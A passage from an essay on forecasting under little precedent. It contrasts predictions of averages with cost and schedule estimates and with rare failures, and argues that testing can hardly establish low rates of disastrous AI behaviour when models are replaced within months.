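A lack of precedent matters least when the prediction is about an average, such as the lift of a wing or the training error of a model, and someone has already measured what that average depends on. The prediction may still fail if the engineers change the design or extend a trend too far, but they can usually find this out cheaply by testing something slightly larger.

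Estimates of cost and completion date are less reliable. Project leaders tend to underestimate both, and their errors grow with the number of things that are new. Merrow and colleagues could correct for this because they had a diagram of each plant and could count its new steps. Nobody has such a diagram for human-level AI, so forecasters don't know how many of the necessary steps engineers have already taken or how large a correction to make. The RAND studies also cover only estimates by people who had already chosen a design, so they are a weak guide to how early or late an outsider's forecast will be.

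Lack of precedent most weakens predictions about rare failures and about behaviour in untested circumstances. Average scores reveal neither. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, its average score will hardly change, and testers would need about three million conversations without a disaster to be 95% sure that the true rate was below one in a million. Those conversations would also have to resemble the ones people will have with the model. Aircraft makers solved this problem by flying nearly the same machine for decades. AI companies collect a great deal of experience with each model, since millions of people use it, but they replace it within months with one trained differently.
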